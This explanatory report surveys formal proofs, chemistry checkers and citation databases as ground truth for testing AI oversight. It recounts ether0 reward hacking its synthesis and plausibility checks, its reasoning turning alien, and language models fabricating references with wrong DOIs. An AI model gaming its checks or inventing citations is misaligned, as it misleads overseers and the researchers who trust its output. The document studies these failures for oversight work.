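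*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of Lean, and noted that no human mathematician had checked the proof. Specialists still accepted the result within a day. Aaronson wrote that he understood little of the techniques so far, but that the Lean versions certified the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. In the past, a complexity theorist would have had to understand a proof like this, or trust a colleague who did, before relying on it.

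Experts still had to judge the theorem's significance, which the Lean code does not establish. The theorem is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Lance Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, called it the most important result of the year in the field, "for now". Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that settling P versus NP would still take new mathematical methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). P versus NP was still open when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, covered the "dual proofs" on 3 December.

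### The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory

The conjecture about permanents involves only matrices, additions and multiplications, so there is little room for disagreement about what it means. Quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is much harder to define. Physicists have used it for decades, but to state that it exists as a mathematical object, one must formally define what would count as that theory.

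An early attempt shows how much a formal proof depends on its definitions. In July 2025, Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, asked Lean users for feedback on a 9,250-line proof about Yang–Mills theory that used no extra axioms and no `sorry`. The final theorem is that some objects satisfy a condition named `is_pure_su3_ym`. The kernel can confirm that the objects satisfy the condition as the file defines it, but a physicist has to read the definition to find out whether it describes Yang–Mills theory.

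In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists in four dimensions, in its "pure" form without matter. It gave the materials to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who reported in a series of statements titled *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). On 3 November Douglas and colleagues were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. They focused on the statement being proved because, as they later wrote, a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid.

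By 25 November they had found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. This is the dangerous kind of mismatch from the subtraction example, since the proof was valid but the theorem fell short of the announcement. Douglas and colleagues then formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The construction was right even though the original theorem did not show it, and the committee accepted the result.

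The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. A proof checker can list every theorem that a formal proof uses, but the list doesn't include an idea taken from someone's paper unless the author mentions it.

The committee withheld OpenAI's materials while it reviewed them, which caused a good deal of controversy. Douglas and colleagues still think a short hold is valuable, because a proof can then appear together with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they decided that the physics community should set such a policy, so they released all the remaining materials and marked each item as unassessed.

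### Proofs about software

Formal proofs can also be about programs. The statement proved is then a specification, a formal description of what the program must or must not do. In the proof about con-leche, for example, de Moura explains that the specification is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out contradictions. A separate proof shows that the translation into a second language follows con-leche's checking algorithm.

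Con-leche's specification does not require a kernel to accept correct proofs. A kernel that rejected every proof would meet the specification, because it would never accept a contradiction, but it would be useless. The evidence that con-leche accepts correct proofs comes from running it on mathlib.

A theorem about software may also hold only within bounds. Suppose someone proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof covers every input within that limit, whereas testers can usually try only a small sample. It doesn't cover larger inputs, and it doesn't show that the program returns the right answer. If a bug had to be fixed before the proof could be completed, the proof doesn't apply to the old version.

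A software specification is also harder to agree on than the statement of a famous conjecture. Mathematicians know what Fermat's Last Theorem means and can compare the formal version with it, whereas users of a software library may never have written down what they want from it. Freedom from memory errors is a convenient target because nearly everyone wants it and it has a precise definition.

### Formal proofs as ground truth

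Formal proofs are useful to oversight researchers mainly because the checker's verdict doesn't get less reliable as the mathematics gets harder. The expert-written solutions in *TheoPhysEval* contained mistakes, whereas the kernel applies the same rules to a school exercise and to a theorem that no living mathematician could have proved. An experimenter could ask people to assess an AI-written theorem far beyond their ability, with help from the oversight method being tested, and score their assessments against Lean's verdict.

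Such an experiment also needs false claims. A rejected proof doesn't show that its theorem is false, so the experimenter needs a formal disproof, such as a counterexample. A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but the prose argument in the accompanying paper may still contain a gap. If overseers assess the prose but are graded against the Lean result, they can be marked wrong for spotting a real mistake. Prose without any Lean code is riskier still. OpenAI had to retract three of the papers from its October release because of a sign error, and none of the three had been formalised.

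Validity was also the easy part of the Yang–Mills case. The five experts had to work out whether the theorem meant what OpenAI said it meant and who deserved credit for it, and a proof checker's kernel could not have settled either question. Knowing that a proof is valid also doesn't mean understanding it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that settled one of his favourite open problems. He presumed that it was correct, partly because there was supposedly a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

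Experimenters can still test whether overseers notice an unfaithful statement by creating the mismatch themselves. They could take a formal statement that experts have approved, weaken a condition or change a definition in some copies, and ask overseers which copies still match the original theorem. The experimenters would know the right answers because they made the changes, but the planted mistakes might not resemble the ones that AI systems make.

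## Chemical databases as checkers of proposed molecules

Chemists cannot derive most facts about a molecule from axioms. A program can count a molecule's nitrogen atoms exactly from its structure, but finding out how well the molecule dissolves in water takes an experiment, or a prediction that may be wrong. Checkers in chemistry therefore combine results of very different reliability, sometimes on a single answer. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, used a set of these checkers in 2025 to train ether0, a language model that answers chemistry questions with molecules.

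### Molecules as text

Language models usually read and write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure with ordinary characters. Letters stand for atoms, atoms written next to each other are bonded, and the reader fills in the hydrogen. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is CCO. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and a digit repeated after two atoms joins them to close a ring. Lower-case letters mark atoms in aromatic rings like the one in benzene. Nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, is NC(=O)c1cccnc1, where the six-membered ring runs from the first "c1" to the last.

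One molecule can have many spellings, as CCO and OCC do for ethanol. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) lists three other ways to write nicotinamide, including c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O, which starts from a different atom, and NC(=O)c8cccnc8, which only renumbers the ring. The checkers for ether0 use RDKit, a free chemistry program, to convert strings to a standard spelling before comparing them. RDKit also rejects strings that describe no possible molecule, such as one with five bonds on a carbon atom.

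### Four kinds of check

A program can check some claims about a molecule by computation alone. It can count the atoms in nicotinamide to confirm the formula C₆H₆N₂O, or search the structure for a particular group of atoms. The result is exact, but like a Lean proof, it depends on definitions. For example, chemistry programs differ on which rings they treat as aromatic.

Researchers can check whether anyone sells nicotinamide by searching suppliers' catalogues. The catalogues' coverage, meaning the share of purchasable compounds they list, limits how reliable the answer is.

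Checking a claim about a molecule's solubility or toxicity requires a measured value. Databases such as ChEMBL, which collects test results on drug-like compounds from the scientific literature, hold millions of these values, but none for molecules that nobody has made.

For a new molecule, a checker can use a learned model to predict the value from measurements of other compounds. Such predictions are the least trustworthy of these verdicts, and they tend to get worse as the molecule becomes less like those in the training data. But a system that designs new molecules depends heavily on them, because the molecules it proposes have no database entries to look up.

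### The checkers behind ether0

In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters on 640,730 problems across 375 tasks. (The abstract of the conference version, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025), gives 577,790 problems.) Every answer is a molecule or a reaction.

| Task | What decides the verdict | Problems |
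|---|---|---|
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | Computation | 18,738 |
| Propose one with a given formula and functional groups | Computation | 74,562 |
| Complete a broken-off SMILES string | Computation | 74,990 |
| Turn a systematic name into a structure | Exact match with the stored structure | 74,994 |
| Identify a natural compound from its formula and source | Close similarity to the stored structure | 74,164 |
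| Turn a description into a structure | Exact match with the stored structure | 54,148 |
| Predict the main product of a reaction | Exact match with the recorded product | 61,205 |
| Propose a one-step synthesis | Catalogue lookup and a learned model | 67,252 |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | Learned model and computation | 115,977 |
| Multiple-choice questions on toxicity, scent and other properties | Measured values and recorded labels | 15,849 |

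Multiple-choice questions make up 364 of the 375 tasks but only about 2.5% of the problems. Narayanan and colleagues used this format for properties that no program can predict accurately. All the options are compounds with known measurements, so the checker compares the model's choice with the answer key. The model can't propose a molecule, and the available measurements limit the number of questions. By contrast, learned models helped to decide nearly three in ten problems, including the largest task.

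The reward for an answer is

reward = format × accuracy

Format is 1 if the answer is between the required markers and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is 1 if the answer passes the task's checks. A correct molecule outside the markers therefore scores 0. FutureHouse gave some partial credit early on, when it trained seven specialist models on different tasks before merging them into one. The specialist for formulas, functional groups and natural compounds received 0.5 if it got the formula right but missed another condition.

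### Checking a proposed synthesis

Retrosynthesis is working backwards from a target molecule to its ingredients. In its summary of an essay by FutureHouse's cofounder Andrew White, *links for july*, a blogger's reading list, quotes a typical problem from ether0's training, a request for "a commercially feasible one-step route" to a target written in SMILES.

Suppose the target is the painkiller paracetamol, CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1, and the model proposes to make it from 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride, a standard route. The checker first looks up both ingredients in a catalogue of compounds for sale. It then runs the Molecular Transformer, a learned model that predicts the product of a reaction. The answer passes if both ingredients are in the catalogue and the predicted product is paracetamol.

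The catalogue lookup has to be fast because training produces a huge number of answers. Narayanan and colleagues use a Bloom filter, which stores a set of items as a row of bits. A tiny filter might have ten bits, numbered 0 to 9 and all initially set to 0. Each of two hash functions turns any string into a number from 0 to 9 that looks random but is always the same for that string. If they turn ethanol into 2 and 7, and acetic acid into 4 and 9, the program stores both compounds by setting bits 2, 4, 7 and 9 to 1.

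To look up a compound, the program computes its two numbers and reads those bits. If aspirin gives 4 and 5, bit 5 is still 0, so aspirin cannot be in the set. If an invented molecule gives 2 and 9, both bits are 1 and the program accepts it, although ethanol set one of them and acetic acid the other. A Bloom filter can thus accept something that isn't in the set, but it never rejects something that is. With n compounds, m bits and k hash functions, the share of absent compounds that it wrongly accepts is about

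(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

For 100 million compounds, a Bloom filter with a billion bits (125 megabytes) and seven hash functions has a false positive rate of 0.8%, or about one in 120. With half the bits and three hash functions, the rate would be about 9%. Narayanan and colleagues don't report the error rate of their filter.

The guarantee covers only the catalogue, which may omit a compound that is on sale or list a discontinued one. The filter is still probably the safest part of this checker, because its wrong acceptances are spread more or less at random across molecules. The Molecular Transformer is more likely to make consistent errors that training can exploit.

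The Transformer may make mistakes often. On the reaction-prediction test set that Narayanan and colleagues compiled, the Molecular Transformer got 64.1% of the products right. ether0 reached 70% on the same test after 46,000 training examples, so it became better at predicting reactions than the model that was checking its syntheses. The Transformer may do better on the retrosynthesis problems themselves, because FutureHouse generated the targets by applying well-known types of reaction to purchasable building blocks. But this also means that possibly nobody has ever made the target or tried the route. A passing answer shows that the Transformer predicts the right product from purchasable ingredients. The check doesn't cover yield, price or safety, which determine whether a route is commercially feasible.

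### Correct answers that no chemist wants

The check took this form because the model kept getting around simpler versions. In an interview for Latent Space's *Automating Science*, White recounts several rounds of reward hacking, in which the model earned a high reward in ways the designers did not intend. At first the model proposed starting from a molecule one atom short of the target and adding the atom. The team then required at least one ingredient in each reaction to be purchasable, but not all of them, since chemists sometimes have ingredients made to order. The model started adding nitrogen gas, which is easy to buy but takes no part in the reaction. When the team required the purchased ingredient to take part, the model added an acid that moved a single atom. The team finally required every ingredient to be purchasable, which led White to build a catalogue and a Bloom filter.

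Exact computation did not prevent unsuitable answers either. Suppose the task is to propose a molecule with the formula C₂H₆O₂. Ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, has that formula and is written OCCO. So does dimethyl peroxide, written COOC, which is explosive. A program that counts atoms is right to accept both, because the task does not require stability. Narayanan and colleagues report that the model inserted peroxides, which contain two linked oxygen atoms, to reach the required number of oxygens, and hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogen atoms, to raise solubility.

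The model also proposed molecules with longer chains of nitrogen. White told his colleagues, many of them computer scientists, that molecules with six nitrogens in a row were impossible. One of them then sent him a new paper in *Nature* reporting the synthesis of a six-nitrogen compound. White regards the model's versions as reward hacking and the real compound as an extraordinary feat of chemistry. Still, a hand-written rule against such molecules would have been wrong within the year. White (2025) announced a 3,500-word essay on "all the ridiculous ways we had to avoid reward hacking" while training ether0.

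Narayanan and colleagues tried to check whether proposed molecules were plausible using hand-written rules, learned models and a standard score of drug-likeness, but the model proposing the molecules could exploit these checks. They found that it worked better to compare each proposal with molecules that someone had evidently made, such as those with a laboratory test listed in ChEMBL. They extracted every ring from the known molecules, as well as fragments consisting of an atom and everything up to two bonds away, and stored these pieces in Bloom filters. A proposed molecule passes only if all of its rings and fragments are in the filters. They applied this check to most of the tasks that require a new molecule, and considered it essential.

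The drawback is that, apart from rare filter errors, the check rejects any molecule with a ring or fragment outside the collection, even if a chemist could make it. Such a rejection is a false flag, meaning that the checker rejects a correct answer. Narayanan and colleagues call the check "relatively conservative" and say that it rejected many answers in training, but they don't estimate how many of those were workable molecules. This matters in a system for designing drugs, where a chemist may be looking for an unfamiliar ring.

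The plausibility check can also accept an unwanted molecule, because a fragment passes if it appears in just one known compound. With the check in place, the model used too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but which drug designers prefer to avoid. FutureHouse then removed many answers containing nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines and some other features from the data it used to merge the specialists. In the last 50 steps of training, it also gave extra reward for correct answers without these features.

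None of these checks covered the reasoning that ether0 writes before its answer. As accuracy rose, that reasoning deteriorated, and made-up words and characters from other scripts appeared in it. When the team filtered out reasoning that contained Arabic characters, Cyrillic ones appeared instead. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) write in *ether0*, their announcement of the model, that the reasoning grew more alien the longer they trained, and that some chemists found it too alien to be useful. An overseer without a checker would have to rely on that reasoning to assess the molecule.

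### Scores from the same checkers

On FutureHouse's own test, ether0 scored higher on every open-answer task than all the other models, which included specialised chemistry models and general-purpose models such as Claude and OpenAI's o1. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, below o1's 52.2%, but it overtook all the frontier models tested when the prompt contained one worked example.

ether0 also beat four human contractors, three with doctorates in organic chemistry or chemical engineering and one still working on a doctorate. Each answered 200 questions for $10 apiece. They could use software to draw molecules but couldn't search the internet or consult PubChem, and FutureHouse left out the questions that they flagged as impossible without such tools. A chemist at work would use a program to turn a systematic name into a structure, so the result says little about how ether0 compares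 with chemists in their normal working conditions.

The comparison with other models has a different weakness. The test used the same kinds of checker, including the plausibility check, that had rewarded ether0 through hundreds of thousands of training problems. The other models had never trained against them. For the solubility task, a higher score means that more of ether0's edits passed a learned model's check, and nobody measured whether the edited molecules dissolve better.

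Bartmann and colleagues built MolecularIQ to avoid using learned models as checkers, because such checkers can be biased and a model can exploit them. All 5,111 questions have answers that RDKit can compute exactly from the structure. Some ask how many rings or branch points a molecule has. Others ask which atoms belong to them, to catch models that guess a plausible number without locating anything in the structure. The rest ask for a molecule that meets certain conditions, such as having a particular functional group.

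Among 38 models with public weights, the best was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, at 47.5%. ether0 scored 6.5%.

| Accuracy on MolecularIQ | Counting | Locating atoms | Proposing molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning effort | 46.8% | 42.5% | 53.7% |
| ether0 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 17.5% |

ether0's first two scores are a little unfair to it. FutureHouse trained it to answer with molecules, whereas these questions ask for numbers, and Narayanan and colleagues warn that training removed much of the model's ability to follow general instructions. The third column is harder to explain away, because proposing molecules is what ether0 is for, and all ten of the best general-purpose models in the comparison did better. Bartmann and colleagues found that most chemistry models did worse than the general models they were built from. The gains on FutureHouse's tasks evidently did not amount to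 a general grasp of molecular structure.

Rewriting the question in an equivalent SMILES spelling lowered the accuracy of all ten leading models. An experimenter could detect this weakness without any chemistry database, because changing the spelling doesn't change the correct answer. The test included none of the strongest closed models, so the scores don't show how well those would do.

MolecularIQ's answers are certain because it includes only questions that a program can answer exactly. This excludes much of chemistry, including solubility, biological activity and the outcomes of reactions. Anyone with RDKit can easily answer the remaining questions, but they could still be useful for testing an oversight method if the overseer doesn't have the program. Bartmann and colleagues provide software that generates new questions from other molecules, which makes it hard for a model to pass by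 memorising the answers.

### When measurements disagree

Measured values cover the properties that chemists care about and don't depend on a model's prediction, but laboratories often get different results for the same compound. Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, examined this in ChEMBL using IC50 values. An IC50 is the concentration of a compound that cuts a biological response, such as an enzyme's activity, by half. They compared pairs of values for the same compound and target protein from different assays.

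In 64% of the pairs, the values differed by more than 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, or about a factor of two, which is roughly the difference expected from experimental error. In 27%, they differed by more than a factor of ten. If a model gives an IC50 of 100 nanomolar and the database has 1,000, the model's figure may be one that another laboratory measured.

Both laboratories may be right, because an IC50 depends on the temperature, the acidity and the amount of the substance that the enzyme normally acts on. ChEMBL also files different variants of a protein under one target. When Landrum and Riniker compared only assays whose recorded conditions matched, the shares fell to 48% and, for disagreements of more than a factor of ten, 13%. But this restriction discarded almost 99% of the data.

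Landrum and Riniker expected better agreement for Ki, a measure of how strongly a compound binds, because it should depend less on assay conditions. The disagreement was about as large, and matching the conditions did not reduce it. Part of it came from 32 assays of a single enzyme. The papers reporting these assays shared a corresponding author and sometimes gave inconsistent results. Landrum and Riniker could confirm the problem only by going back to the original papers, which did not explain the source of the variation.

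Agreement between entries can also mislead. Landrum and Riniker removed pairs of identical values because two experiments rarely give exactly the same result and the later paper had probably copied the earlier one. They also removed pairs that differed by a factor of exactly 1,000, which suggests that someone copied the value with the wrong unit. An experimenter who accepts an entry because a second source confirms it may therefore be counting one measurement twice.

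Some entries don't record exactly what the number measures. Researchers estimate how well a drug passes through the gut wall by testing it on a layer of human intestinal cells, and the result depends on the direction the drug crosses in. *CAPRICHO*, which describes a tool for cleaning ChEMBL data, reports that the database uses 17 different unit notations for this property. The tool found no recognised statement of the direction for 31.9% of the 6,477 measurements. Faults like these carry over into test sets, and *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies* found conflicting labels for the same molecule in two popular collections.

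These findings suggest how to ask questions that a measurement can settle, though they don't apply directly to ether0, which used ChEMBL as a source of molecules and took its multiple-choice answers from other datasets. Sorting compounds into active and inactive helps only if the assays are comparable. Landrum and Riniker found that such labels agreed at less than 0.6 across loosely matched assays and at 0.83 to 0.91 across closely matched ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An experimenter could also ask which of two compounds is more potent in the same assay, and use only pairs whose measured potencies are far apart. FutureHouse did something similar in its comparative questions, such as those about acidity, where it required the right option to differ from the reference compound by at least ten percentile points.

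## Scholarly citations and bibliographic databases

People seldom disagree about whether a journal published a particular paper, whereas two careful laboratories can disagree about how strongly a compound blocks an enzyme. Papers also list their sources in a fairly standard form, and a program can look those sources up in several large indexes.

Crossref, a non-profit whose members are mostly publishers, registers digital object identifiers (DOIs) and keeps the title, authors, journal and date that the publisher supplies with each one. The DOI of Watson and Crick's paper on DNA, for example, is 10.1038/171737a0. OpenAlex, a non-profit index, also covers works without a Crossref DOI. The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, which indexes biomedical papers, and PubMed Central, which holds full texts. Crossref also owns the Retraction Watch database, which lists retracted papers and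 the reasons for their retraction.

The reference lists together form a citation graph, in which each paper is a node and each citation is a link from the citing paper to the cited one. A paper's citation count is its number of incoming links. A link usually doesn't record why one paper cites another.

### Following one reference

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from 2024, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced it. A checker can use an index to confirm that the paper exists and that the cited authors, year and identifier are correct, and can look for the paper in the Retraction Watch database. But the checker has to read the paper to find that it contradicts the claim, because it says that "reference answers should not change over time".

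A checker has to compare the details registered under an identifier with those in the citation, because a working identifier may belong to a different article. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 references it supplied for reviews of mental health research. It gave DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs belonged to unrelated articles.

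Some fabricated references closely resemble real ones. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a reference to the paper on the Self-Refine method that gave the correct identifier but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. İlter calls such mixtures chimeric references. Other fabrications attribute a nonexistent paper to a real scholar. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson about a citation to a paper she had never written.

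*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary that *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to turn into formatted references, and didn't check the result. Most of the dozen or so references in the published article do not appear in any public database. PubMed would have supplied the correct details for each number.

The result of a retraction check depends on when someone runs it. According to *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology*, the journal's retracted fake papers received an average of 4.3 citations each before retraction and 4.1 afterwards. A check could have alerted only the authors who cited a paper after its retraction.

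### Programs that check reference lists

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a citation checker from several AI components. One extracts the references from a PDF, and another compares each of them with references the system has already verified. If there is no close match, the system searches the web, reads the top results and compares the title, authors, venue and identifier. If a reference fails, the system runs a slower search of Google Scholar and publishers' pages. It labels references that fail again as "fake", which includes real papers cited with the wrong authors or venue.

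Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit on references from real manuscripts. It missed 23 of 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 correct references. GPTZero, a commercial checker, flagged 1,358 of the same correct references. Shi and colleagues also made a second test set by altering correct references, and they regard its results as consistent with those from real manuscripts. GPTZero did catch 72% of the fakes in both sets, but the rate of false flags was not consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 correct references from real manuscripts and none of the 3,586 in the artificial set, so artificial test data can evidently hide false flags completely.

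Other evaluations also found many false flags. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free tools on 104 hand-checked references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared checkers on 2,526 references. Most of the faulty references were made by altering real entries.

| Checker | Tested by | Faulty references caught | Correct references flagged |
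|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5% |
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 72% | 47% |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |
| DOI lookup only | Kim and colleagues | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | Kim and colleagues | 97% | 48% |
| Rules first, then Sonnet 4.6 with searches | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 4% |

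GPT-5.1 did badly on correct references because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database covers only part of the literature. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every source lacks it or its details conflict with the record. Their two-stage checker settles clear cases with fixed rules and passes uncertain ones to a language model. They developed the rules alongside the test, so they treat the checker's score as an upper bound.

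False flags matter so much because most references are real. If a share p of references is fabricated, and a checker catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of its flags that are right is

pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 20 references in 1,000 were fabricated, Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of them but also flag about 158 of the 980 real ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. Someone has to check each flagged reference before accusing an author of fabrication.

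The ranking of checkers also depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference, and conferences have not agreed on a definition. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real papers cited with wrong details as false accusations, the fixed rules alone did better than the two-stage checker.

### Counting fabricated references

The largest count of fabricated references comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, first in OpenAlex and a similar index and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail to match because of odd formatting or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers took the failure rate from before language models became popular as a baseline and counted only the failures above it. This method estimates the total without determining whether any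 individual reference is fabricated.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Projected to the end of the year, the excess came to an estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. Any other change that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate, but the excess was larger in papers with more signs of AI writing. At arXiv's rate, nine in ten of the references flagged as fabricated would be real, even with Kim's two-stage checker.

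An audit in *The Lancet* identified individual fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr report that it found 4,046 in 2,810 papers, out of about 2.5 million in PubMed Central. One paper in 2,828 was affected in 2023 and one in 277 by early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The audit's count is lower partly because it included a reference only if it had a DOI or PubMed number that didn't match the cited details and its title appeared in none of the major databases, so it missed fabricated references with no identifier.

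Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, began it after a journal editor noticed a fake reference that a chatbot had added to one of his own commentaries. Topaz told 林 (2026), in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the audit's checking system was 91% accurate. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. In the worst case he describes, 18 of the 30 references checked in one paper were fabricated.

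Computer science conferences have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. According to Kim and colleagues, GPTZero found 53 affected papers among the 4,841 accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Reviewers and editors seem to catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

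Counts of fabricated citations can be badly wrong if nobody checks them by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of language model research could not be traced. A recheck prompted by a reader's question showed that the citation-checking program had read the references from PDFs, where missing spaces often fused a DOI with the text after it. None of the 939 citations the program had labeled phantoms was fabricated.

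İlter then read the references from the authors' source files and found 13 fabrications among 9,012, or 0.14%. Eleven of them were in two papers. Nine were in papers from which the first program had failed to extract any references.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test whether the references a model cites exist and whether they support the sentences that cite them. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test has to support its factual claims with citations in the text.

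For the first three subjects, a pipeline splits the answers into single claims and searches for each cited source in up to five rounds. It downloads web pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant passages, and gives one verdict on the reference and another on whether the source supports the claim. For programming, where citations are less common, it looks for invented software packages and functions instead.

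Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if either verdict is negative. Subtracting the rate of bad references from the overall rate therefore gives the share of claims with a good reference that doesn't support them. These are the results for research questions:

| Model | Reference missing or wrong | Reference correct but claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
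| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Web search removed most of the bad references for both models. For GPT-5.2 it barely changed the second column, so a checker that only looks up references would have recorded a large improvement and missed most of the remaining errors. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often find a paper but can't open the PDF to read the details.

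The second column is less certain than the first. In a check on about 120 claims, the pipeline agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of verdicts about content. The rates also don't describe ordinary use, because the questions are deliberately difficult and half of the research questions come from papers with 30 citations or fewer.

People make these mistakes too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources they cite. They distinguish citation errors, such as a misspelled name, from quotation errors, in which the statement misrepresents the source. They estimate that 16.9% of statements contain a quotation error and 8.0% contain a serious one. In one serious case, authors described how a memory disorder affects patients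 and cited sources that never mention the disorder. In a minor case, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became "42 patients".

The rate has not improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, put it at 25.4%, but the difference comes from a change in how they count. The new method gives 17.0% for the older studies.

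These figures come from medicine and are not directly comparable with HalluHard's, because its pipeline checks smaller claims on harder questions. But they show that an experimenter can't assume a published citation supports the claim it is attached to. If statements from medical papers served as the answer key, about one in twelve would be seriously wrong.

### Citation counts as a measure of quality

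A citation graph shows which of two papers has more citations, but it doesn't establish that the more cited paper is better. Citation counts are still a tempting label for research quality because a program can count citations instantly for millions of papers, whereas a person has to read a source to find out whether it supports a claim.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models on 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, and the models predicted from the titles and abstracts which had more citations. A correct prediction earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The best model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, just above the 81.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

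Tong and colleagues defend citations as the combined verdict of a research community, formed over years by people who know the subject. They cite the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified critics. Their best evidence is that the training carried over to peer review scores. Given pairs of submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR, the same model picked the higher-scored one 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%. The gains persisted when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so the model had learned more than which authors are famous.

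But the model received only titles and abstracts, so it could not check whether the data were real or the proofs valid, and a fraudulent study with an attractive abstract could score well. Reviewers and citing authors may both favour fashionable topics, which would explain some of the agreement between review scores and citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first.

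In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that the pairs compare papers with different aims, so a model can learn which topics are popular. They graded papers on a five-level scale by citations per year and trained a model to predict the grade from a research goal and an idea for pursuing it. The model got 48.0% of the grades exactly right, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. However, the grades adjust for a paper's age but not its field, so an idea in a crowded area still tends to get a higher grade.

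Both teams then used their predictor as a reward to train a second model to propose research ideas. In Tong's experiment, a panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from an ordinary language model not trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Citations therefore account for only part of the gain, and nobody has carried out the ideas to see whether they are good.

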